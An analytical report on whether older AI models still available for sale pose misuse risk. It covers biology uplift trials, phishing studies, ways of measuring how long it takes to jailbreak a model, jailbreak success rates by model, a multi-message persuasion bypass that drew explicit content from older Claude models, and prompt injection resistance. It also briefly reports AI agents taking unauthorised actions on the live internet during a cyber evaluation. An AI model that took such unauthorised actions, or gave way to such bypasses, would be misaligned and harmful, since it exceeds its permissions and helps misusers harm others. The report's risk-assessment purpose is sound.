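The Fable 5 tests compared models with each other and involved no attackers. To find out how much a model helps a person, researchers have to give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group succeed. Biology has the best evidence of this kind.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the techniques. The AI group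 could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

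The AI group did modestly better on individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across Tasks 2 to 5, it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, and even a lower chance of success with AI, but it makes an uplift much above 2.6 times unlikely.

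This result was surprising to the specialists and skilled forecasters in a companion survey, who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. One of the trial's co-authors noted in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Despite this evidence of capability, the models provided very little uplift in the trial. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

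Zhang and colleagues got a very different result on computer-based biology tasks, which included troubleshooting questions and long design problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, and ten of them did most of the written work. But the gap is too big for sample size to explain, since even the bottom of the range is above the top of Hong and colleagues' range. The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different tasks, since AI was much better at supplying answers than at helping novices carry them out by hand.

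In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. This matters for premise 2 because, if the user is the bottleneck, a better model may not help much more than a worse one. The user's lack of skill limits the result much less when a model can carry out a hacking task by itself.

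#### Older models against newer ones

Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, because specialised biology tools had improved since the trial and people were getting better at using AI. The trial was also too small given the success rates observed, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show whether AI would help someone through a whole project.

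The trial's age, though, makes it better evidence about legacy models. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 and, in the last weeks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but some were still on sale late in 2026. The trial is some of the most direct evidence available that models of that generation, even with classifiers off, give novices doing laboratory work little help beyond what the internet provides. Premise 3 therefore looks reasonably good in that setting, but the trial provides no evidence about experts or hacking.

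Even that support could weaken without any change to the models. Hong and colleagues point out that better interfaces and tools built on a model could help people get more out of it. Someone who has used chatbots every day for two years may also get more from Opus 4.1 in late 2026 than a student did after four hours of training in 2025. Better public tools reduce an old model's uplift, but nobody has measured whether that reduction is larger than the increase from more skilled users.

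No published trial appears to have directly compared an older model with a newer one. Zhang and colleagues came closest by accident, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through their data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. This is very weak evidence that the upgrade made no difference, because those participants chose the newer model themselves and also had access to other strong models. Hong and colleagues' participants could also switch freely between models, so one model's contribution can't be separated from another's.

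A trial of the numbered argument would need at least three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and a legacy model, and one with the internet and that model's successor. The gap between the first two groups would show what the legacy model adds for someone with no other AI. The gap between the last two would show whether the successor is much more useful, as premise 2 claims. To find the legacy model's net risk, researchers would also need to compare people who have every other available model with people who have all of those plus the legacy model.

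Such a trial would still measure success at a task, not risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, and they linked that result to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgment that isn't based on observed outbreaks. It makes sense that risk would rise by less than task success, though, because someone who gets better at laboratory work still has to want to cause an outbreak, obtain the materials and avoid being caught.

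## How much capability a misuse needs, and how much an old model has

Laboratory work is hard to learn from any chatbot, but many other harmful tasks are easy even for a model that its developer replaced two years ago. Premise 2 of the numbered argument, that the old model can do less than the new one, is almost always true. However, the difference protects people only if the misuser needs the extra ability.

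Suppose a particular misuser succeeds with probability P(old) with the old model's help and P(new) with the new one's. Having to use the old model lowers their chance of success by P(new) − P(old), and premise 2 reduces risk only to the extent that this difference is large. For some misuses, the chance of success rises with capability and then levels off, because the model is already good enough and other things limit the misuser. These low-ceiling misuses probably include explicit material, scam messages, harassment and simple malicious code. In open-ended misuses, such as finding unknown software flaws or doing novel biological research, every gain in capability helps.

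With invented numbers, a scammer might fool 5% of recipients with emails written by a 2024 model and 5.2% with emails written by a 2026 model. The hospital attacker might find a usable flaw in 2% of attempts with the old model and 20% with the new one. The attacker therefore has a strong reason to try to get past the new model's safeguards, while the scammer has none.

The same field can contain tasks that need little capability and tasks that need much more. In the Fable 5 dispute, writing the demonstration exploit needed little, since even Haiku 4.5 managed it, but finding the flaws may have needed more.

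An old model doesn't necessarily add much risk for a misuse with a low ceiling, because a dozen other chatbots may write an equally passable scam email. In that case, the old model adds little risk because people can use other chatbots. A developer who instead claims that its old model is too weak to matter is wrong about low-ceiling misuse, even if the model does no extra harm.

### Explicit material from three older Claude models

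In August 2026 TechCrunch, a technology news site, asked older Claude models for explicit sexual content, which Anthropic forbids. Opus 4.6 complied with all ten direct requests, according to 凤凰网's *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026). Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 also complied after persuasion over several messages, a weakness discovered by an independent researcher in Britain. Versions from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 resisted the same persuasion, according to Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026). An outside AI safety researcher reviewed the method at TechCrunch's request and found it reasonable.

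Ten requests is a small sample, so Opus 4.6's true compliance rate could be somewhat below 100%. A model that refused a quarter of such requests would still comply with all ten about one time in eighteen. A rate somewhat below 100% would make little difference to a user who can ask again.

Even Opus 3 and the small Haiku 4.5 could write what the user wanted. Opus 5 is far more capable than either, but only its refusals made a difference in these tests. Premise 2 is true of these models, but that provides no protection here.

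The tests are weaker evidence about harm. Explicit fiction is easy to find without AI, and an adult who asks for it breaks Anthropic's rules without necessarily hurting anyone. The British researcher worried mainly about children and teenagers. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, but 3% of the 13- to 17-year-olds in a 2025 Pew survey said they had used Claude. Colorado recently passed a law requiring operators of conversational AI to estimate their users' ages and prevent sexually explicit output for users they know to be minors. Begeek suggested that an easy jailbreak could undermine a company's claim to have taken every technically feasible measure. The better refusals in Anthropic's newer models would undermine that claim further.

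Anthropic kept all three models available after the tests, and Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure Foundry also offered Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. In early December Anthropic still listed Opus 4.6 as active, with a retirement date no earlier than 5 February 2027. It could have retired Haiku 4.5 as early as 15 October but had not announced a shutdown.

A lot of software depends on these models. On one August day, customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, sent Opus 4.6 about 1.17 million requests totaling 46 billion tokens. That is about 39,000 tokens per request, which looks much more like programs processing code and long documents than people writing erotica. Haiku 4.5 handled 5 million requests on its busiest day that month.

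Anthropic replied that sexual and romantic conversations made up under 0.1% of the total in its own research. It also argued that the results don't imply similar weaknesses in more dangerous areas such as cyberattacks and biology, which have their own safeguards. In July it had said that it treats forbidden content as a spectrum from benign to harmful, and that for the mildest cases it may only increase monitoring. The British researcher had reported the problem by email and through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding security faults, but received only automatic replies.

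Anthropic's main point is right in general, because a classifier that looks for weapons requests is separate from the refusals that failed here. However, its reply is strongest for Opus 4.6 in biology and noticeably weaker elsewhere. Opus 4.6 has Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against weapons requests, but it may lack any that block cyber requests. For Haiku 4.5, which was released at ASL-2, Anthropic relies mostly on the model's limited ability.

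### Scam messages

Fraud does more obvious damage. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested whether chatbots could write phishing emails that would work on older people. Phishing means tricking people into revealing sensitive information such as passwords or bank details.

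Researchers working with the news agency Reuters recruited 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers had agreed to join a behavioural study on emails, and each received one to three messages written by a chatbot. Twelve people (11%) clicked the link, which led to a page explaining the study, so nobody lost money.

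According to Reuters' own article, which Carrier Management (2025) republished, the reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, much as a criminal group might. The article also cites Proofpoint, a security company whose clients send test scam emails to their own staff. Of those emails, 5.8% succeeded. That is a share of emails, while the 11% is a share of people, so the two figures don't show that chatbots doubled the success rate. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 emails, so their comparable figure is about 4.5%.

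The chatbots' emails therefore did about as well as ordinary test scams, though the two were tested on different groups of people. The volunteers may also have been warier than usual, since they knew the study was about email and received several messages within a few days.

No volunteers received emails written by people, so the study can't show how much the chatbots added. An earlier study that Heiding led made that comparison with university students and found ChatGPT's phishing emails as effective as human ones. If that holds generally, a scammer gains little or no persuasiveness from a chatbot, but does gain speed, low cost and fluency in languages they don't speak, all of which an old model provides.

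The results also vary by chatbot:

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Emails that drew a click |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 |

Reuters warned against reading these results as a ranking, since the study was not designed to compare the chatbots. The samples are also too small to rank them. With no clicks on 33 emails, ChatGPT's true click rate could still be as high as about 10%, above the 9% observed for Meta AI. The table shows no sign that stronger models write more effective scams, though the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

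In a separate test, Heiding and Lermen sent 40 requests for scam messages to each of six models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help, but Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4 and OpenAI is about to shut down GPT-5. Each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four styles of request.

Older models could already draft scam emails as well as the task requires. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described the model as useful for drafting phishing emails. Criminals have also used later models. Three people forced to work in online fraud compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, rehearse conversations and answer victims' questions. One of them, Duncan Okindo, got out in April 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced whichever model he was using.

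Heiding and Lermen point out that a model can keep up a believable conversation for days or weeks while it builds the victim's trust. A newer model might do that noticeably better than an older one, particularly if it ran many conversations without supervision, so a result about single emails may not apply to these longer scams.

### Finding unknown software flaws

Opus 4.6, the model that wrote explicit content on request, had been Anthropic's strongest at finding software flaws six months earlier. When Anthropic released it in February 2026, the company claimed that it was better than any other model at finding real vulnerabilities in code, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 4.6 improves agentic performance and model safety* (2026). It also reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's cyber risk tests, so those tests could no longer measure the full extent of its ability.

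Four newer versions of Opus have come out since, but a misuser who gets past the safeguards on Opus 4.6 in December has the same ability that led the field in February. The competition has changed, though, which matters for finding software flaws because a flaw stops being useful once someone has found and repaired it. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find and fix flaws in open-source software. An attacker trying to break into widely used, well-maintained software probably needs a better model than the ones defenders have already run over the same code, so premise 2 does offer real protection there.

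When defenders use newer models to find and fix software flaws, a hospital that runs an obscure scheduling program or hasn't installed last year's updates gets much less protection than one with widely used, up-to-date software. Defenders may never have used a capable model to check the scheduling program. An attacker only needs a model that finds flaws better than whatever the hospital has used to check its systems.

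### Biology

Biology is harder to judge because the evidence is mostly about what models know. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge that would be useful to a misuser, but a high score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through making a weapon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new model, used only the 107 of 279 questions that don't need images. Human experts answered 21.1% of these correctly.

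Because that figure is so low, a model that got 25% right would beat the average virologist but still be wrong three times out of four, and a novice would have to guess which answers to trust. Gains well beyond expert level could therefore still matter, so virology troubleshooting looks like an open-ended misuse.

Older models have already outscored the experts, as o3 did on troubleshooting questions in 2025. Beam, from late 2026, is among the highest-scoring models on the text-only questions, so Premise 2 holds in the sense that newer models score highest. But a legacy model from 2025 already answers such questions better than most people a novice could ask.

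#### The dispute over 2024's models

Researchers disagree about whether older models are dangerous. A 2024 study by RAND, a US research institute, found that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Late that year, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology also concluded that AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond existing sources of information, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), however, reported that models had improved substantially since May 2024 on tests of expertise relevant to biological weapons, and warned that large-scale risks from near-future models were becoming harder to rule out.

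RAND then published the opposite view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They listed the "elements of success" in weapons development that a model can put into words, such as how to acquire materials and carry out procedures. They then examined Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

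If they are right, a 2024 model has enough capability to matter in biology, and being two years behind is no protection. But their finding is about capability, and besides an accurate description of a procedure, a novice needs manual skill and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong before the written instructions would reveal it. The best reason to doubt that accurate guidance leads to success is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices given stronger models from 2025 showed no clear gain on the core tasks.

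The trial tested novices, but Brent and McKelvey worry about motivated users, some of whom may have relevant training, so it doesn't fully address their concern either. Someone who knows how to handle cells but not which steps to follow could benefit greatly from a correct description. An old model may remove the main obstacle for that person, and a new one might remove it only slightly faster.

Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own API in October 2025, while GPT-4o is still on OpenAI's API. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, so copies will remain in circulation whatever Meta decides. If Brent and McKelvey are right about all three models, retiring GPT-4o would remove a dangerous source of help, but a determined misuser with enough computing power could run Llama instead. If the sceptics are right, retiring GPT-4o would do little because it never helped misusers much.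 The net risk from GPT-4o may therefore be small on either view.

Brent and McKelvey wanted better benchmarks that test each element of success, but conceded that it may already be too late for them to make a difference. The disagreement matters less for newer models, since Anthropic already treats even the small Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. Each new generation that developers place in this category will later add to the number of legacy models with dangerous knowledge.

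### Why capability isn't fixed at release

Developers test a model's capability around the time they release it. Better software and more skilled users can get more out of the same model later. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such improvements are worth. They looked at five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser or a calculator
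- better prompting
- scaffolding, meaning programs that break a job into steps or coordinate several copies of a model
- methods for choosing the best of many answers
- better data for further training

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C, and the model scores 60% on a test when it has a web browser. If a model without a browser would need a larger amount of training, C′, to reach 60%, then

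compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that, on this test, the browser was worth as much as five times the training.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" draws on published results rather than new experiments. Where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without one, the ratio of their training compute gives a minimum value for the gain. Toolformer, for instance, has 6.7 billion parameters and learned to use a search engine, a calculator and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the tools were therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

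Some of their other estimates are below.

| Enhancement | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, compared with the plain model | Further training needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | 10 times | No |
| Including a few solved examples | A set of language tasks | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times | No |
| Agent software with several copies of the model | Programming problems | More than 10 | About 80 times | No |
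| Web browser | Question answering | More than 13 | About the same | Yes, at about 0.01% of the original training |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | More than 26 | 200 times | Yes, at about 0.05% |

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and they are cheap by a developer's standards. The researchers cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Further training at 1% of that price would cost $500,000, and at 0.01% it would cost $5,000.

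The first three rows matter most for a legacy endpoint because they require only ordinary access. Anyone who can send requests to an old model can add solved examples to their requests or run the model inside newer agent software written by someone else. Even the expensive options cost little for a single attempt. At Opus 4.5's price of $25 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs 2.5 cents, and 80 times that is $2. Further training is harder for a misuser to get because it requires the model's parameters or a developer that offers training as a service.

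The old model doesn't necessarily catch up, because the new model can use the same tools. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more. Some enhancements don't work at all until a model is big enough. Both models can therefore improve while the gap stays the same or grows. This isn't a problem for premise 2, but it may undermine premise 3, which depends on what the old model can do in absolute terms. An old model that was too weak at release to help with an attack could become useful enough with better software, even as its successor moves further ahead.

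The 2023 figures probably overstate how much a recent model can still gain. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so Opus 4.6 already had many of these improvements at release. A 2024 model such as GPT-4o probably has more to gain from outside software. Each estimate is also specific to one test, and Davidson and colleagues had low confidence in any single one. None of the tests in the table measures a dangerous task, so a large gain in mathematics doesn't establish a large gain in finding software flaws.

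They concluded that developers should leave a safety buffer by applying stronger protections before a model reaches the level known to be hazardous. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues followed similar reasoning when they gave gpt-oss a browser and extra training before measuring what it could do. A buffer is especially useful for a model that will stay on sale for years, because it has to account for software that doesn't exist yet.

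Newer agent software could matter for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic chose its lower safeguard level based on what the model could do in October 2025. Anyone using it in December 2026 can use agent software released in the year since. The model received five million requests on its busiest August day, most of them surely harmless. The release tests can't show whether Haiku 4.5 would still fall below Anthropic's threshold with the newer software. Anthropic could find out by repeating its dangerous-capability tests with the best tools now available.

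## How safeguard strength is measured, and how it ages

Repeating Anthropic's capability tests on Haiku 4.5 would show what someone misusing the model could do once its safeguards failed. Premise 4 of the numbered argument is about how hard it is to make safeguards fail. That difficulty protects people only if newer models are harder to misuse than older ones, and hard enough that a determined person gives up or settles for the weaker model.

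### What a refusal rate leaves out

The refusal rate is the easiest measure of safeguard strength. A tester sends a model a few hundred harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. This is a fair guide to what happens when someone gives up after one refusal, but a determined misuser tries again.

If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent. People learn from their failures, which improves their odds, while some models refuse every rewording of the same request. Bypassing the safeguards of a model with a 99% refusal rate could therefore take anywhere from an afternoon to months.

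The refusal rate also doesn't reflect account bans. If the developer bans anyone who makes ten suspicious requests, the misuser in this example has about a 10% chance of success per account and will need around ten accounts on average, even though the refusal rate is still 99%.

### Measuring evasion cost

A better measure is the time and effort a misuser must spend to get harmful help despite the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could measure this. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, contributed to the paper. Its example uses a hypothetical developer, so it offers a method but no results.

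The developer asks experts to write harmful requests covering the steps on which a real misuser would need help. A red team, paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get as many of those requests answered as possible. Its members can take the requests in any order, search the internet for known jailbreaks and buy others on black markets. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards), so a vague or garbled answer scores low.

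The result is a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time spent on evasion. These invented figures show two red teamers working on the same 50 requests:

| Hours spent on evasion | Requests fulfilled by tester A | Requests fulfilled by tester B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 45 | 4 |

Tester A got nothing for six hours and then found a jailbreak that worked on almost everything. Tester B found a new jailbreak for each answer. At six hours B looked like the bigger threat, but two hours later A had eleven times as many answers. The developer combines all the testers' curves and extends the trend beyond the hours tested.

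Clymer and colleagues score account bans separately, because banning the red team during the main test would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. The developer instead leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty for each ban. To set the penalty, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts, and experts estimate how long it would take to use methods that are illegal to test. If a replacement account takes eight hours and tester A would have lost three, A's 45 answers count as taking 32 hours instead of 8.

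The hypothetical developer also updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its classifiers catch, that people post online or that researchers report for a reward. This can force misusers to keep finding new jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and the developer blocks ten of them during a misuser's two-month project. The misuser then spends 70 hours on evasion, compared with seven on an endpoint that nobody updates.

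These hours can be used directly in a risk estimate as the extra time an attack takes. The method suits long projects, and Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as more than two weeks' work by a novice with under $30,000. They warn that the same case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. For example, a scammer who wants one good email needs the safeguards to fail only once.

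### How much a jailbreak opens up

Two jailbreaks that take equally long to find can give a misuser very different amounts of help. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three classes: minor, narrow harmful and universal. A minor jailbreak gets past a safeguard but doesn't give much real help towards serious harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak gives real help with only a particular task or a small group of tasks. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, such as everything a developer blocks in cybersecurity.

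Tester A found a jailbreak that was close to universal, while tester B found only narrow ones. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable 5 bypass was relatively minor.

A jailbreak's coverage matters most to an attacker with a long project. Breaking into a hospital's network might take dozens of different requests, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to look for another one whenever a request falls outside what it covers. A universal jailbreak gives them most of what they would get from a model with no safeguards.

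### Expert time to break successive models

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the best public figures on how the effort needed to evade safeguards has changed. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and these jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The effort required increased, at least in biology. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one leading system's protections against biological misuse. The same kind of test on a system released six months later took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

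AISI didn't name the two systems, and they may come from different companies, so the later one isn't necessarily the earlier one's successor. In the ten-minute test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour test required developing a new jailbreak. Some of the 40-fold gap may therefore reflect how much attackers already knew about the earlier system's weaknesses.

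Protection also varied a lot by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

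| System | Kind of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed leading system, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Systems in Davies's talk | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Systems in Davies's talk | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |

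Premise 4 looks weak for experts, because six or seven hours isn't much for someone prepared to spend weeks on an attack. It looks stronger for novices, who would take longer and might never succeed. It barely applies outside the few subjects that developers defend most heavily, because on other subjects a misuser may find the newest model about as easy to break as an old one.

There is no comparable time for GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5. Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card, reported that AISI had again found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests. AISI's August 2026 findings on GPT-5.6 Sol concern AI agents that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cyber evaluation. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026) reports that two of the 19 incidents involved GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately switched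 off the developers' safety classifiers, so these incidents don't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards stop misusers.

A newer, more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that safeguard strength depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences.

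### Older models that were weaker, and some that weren't

The clearest evidence that older models can be easier to misuse comes from NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025). Its reporters used one simple jailbreak prompt to ask several OpenAI models for help with weapons and other serious harm.

| Model | Place in OpenAI's range at the time | How often the jailbreak worked |
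|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Flagship | 0 of 20 tests |
| GPT-5 mini | Smaller model of the same generation | 49% |
| o4-mini | Older model still available in ChatGPT | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight models | 243 of 250 tests (97%) |

The jailbreak failed in all 20 tests on GPT-5. Its true success rate on that model could still be as high as about 14%, but that is far below the rates for the other models. OpenAI told NBC News that o4-mini had passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release in April 2025. Six months later, the jailbreak worked on o4-mini in almost every test.

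Age doesn't fully explain weaker refusals, because GPT-5 mini was as new as GPT-5. ChatGPT switched users to GPT-5 mini automatically when they reached a usage limit, which for free users was ten messages in five hours. Users who kept asking could therefore get the weaker refusals without choosing a different model.

NBC News tested only one prompt, so its refusal rates don't show how long GPT-5 would have kept refusing someone who tried other methods. The jailbreak's success also doesn't prove that the answers were useful. A biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University read ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons and found that individual steps often looked correct, but seemed to come from different sources and would probably not have worked together.

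#### Refusals that got worse

In some of OpenAI's own tests, the newer model did worse. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), which covers the August update of that model, compares several generations on difficult prompts drawn from real conversations. Each score is the share of answers that didn't break OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers and other protections around the models.

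| Kind of request | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, first version | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.827 | 0.765 |

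GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced on sexual content and gore. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the other categories shown, including extremism. The first version of GPT-5.5 Instant also scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on sexual content and gore, but later updates improved its scores on both.

The illicit behaviour rows matter most for misuse, and their scores improved over the whole period. GPT-5.3 Instant gave an unacceptable answer to about one in 15 of the nonviolent prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol to about one in 330. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the results could exaggerate the weaknesses of older models.

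The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) shows the same decline on sexual content. When OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that rule-breaking answers would rise from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%. The rise is small in absolute terms, and OpenAI added a separate protection meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching ChatGPT users.

GPT-4o, which is still on sale, once did better than its successor, GPT-5, in tests by outside companies. The AI security companies SPLX and NeuralTrust tested GPT-5 soon after its release. *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release*, a summary from the United Nations University (UNU), gives GPT-4o a safety score of 97% and GPT-5 only 55% when both had "hardened" prompts. Hardened prompts include protective instructions, which businesses add when they build chatbots for customers.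 A misuser with their own API account would leave those instructions out, so the 97% doesn't show how GPT-4o would respond to that person. Despite GPT-5's 55% score, NBC News had no successes in 20 tests on it, which shows how much these rates depend on the attack.

#### Attacks through somebody else's assistant

Newer models have improved much more clearly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that somebody else's AI system reads. In an OpenAI test with attacks placed in search results and software tools, the score rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

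Premise 4 doesn't hold for this kind of misuse, because the model was chosen by the business that built the assistant, perhaps two years ago, and not by the attacker. If the hospital runs an assistant on an old model, the attacker faces that model's weaker resistance without opening an account.

### How safeguards age

While a model's trained refusals stay fixed, misusers keep learning how to get past them. Clymer and colleagues point out that release lets far more people look for weaknesses than any red team could include. Most of them mean no harm, but some share what they find, and misusers can copy it.

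The seven hours in AISI's test are therefore the time the first person needed to break that system. If that person published the jailbreak and the developer did nothing, the next person might need only a few minutes, as AISI's expert did with the weakness that was already public. By October 2025, researchers and frequent users had publicly documented thousands of jailbreaks, according to NBC News.

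Attack methods also improve. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer can prepare its next model for such attacks, but a 2024 model's refusals predate them.

Developers also shift their attention to newer models. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A company has little reason to use that much computing on a model it is about to retire. NBC News sent OpenAI its findings, but when it published its results, OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the jailbreak in several of the models. Anthropic likewise kept Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 available after TechCrunch's tests.

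Misusers can also move on to other models, and fewer people will look for new jailbreaks in a model that hardly anyone uses. But known jailbreaks keep working unless the developer blocks them.

Newer safeguards aren't always stronger, because they have been in public use for less time. Amazon reported bypassing Fable 5's safeguards within days of the model's launch. A classifier that a developer has been repairing for a year could well be harder to bypass than one deployed last week.

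### Keeping an old endpoint's safeguards current

The protections around a model can make a large difference. Tested without them, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 Thinking, but OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. Some of that activity is legitimate work, and blocking ten times more of it doesn't mean the safeguards are ten times harder to evade. But if most of the improvement comes from the protections around the model, a developer could add them to an older model and get much of the same benefit.

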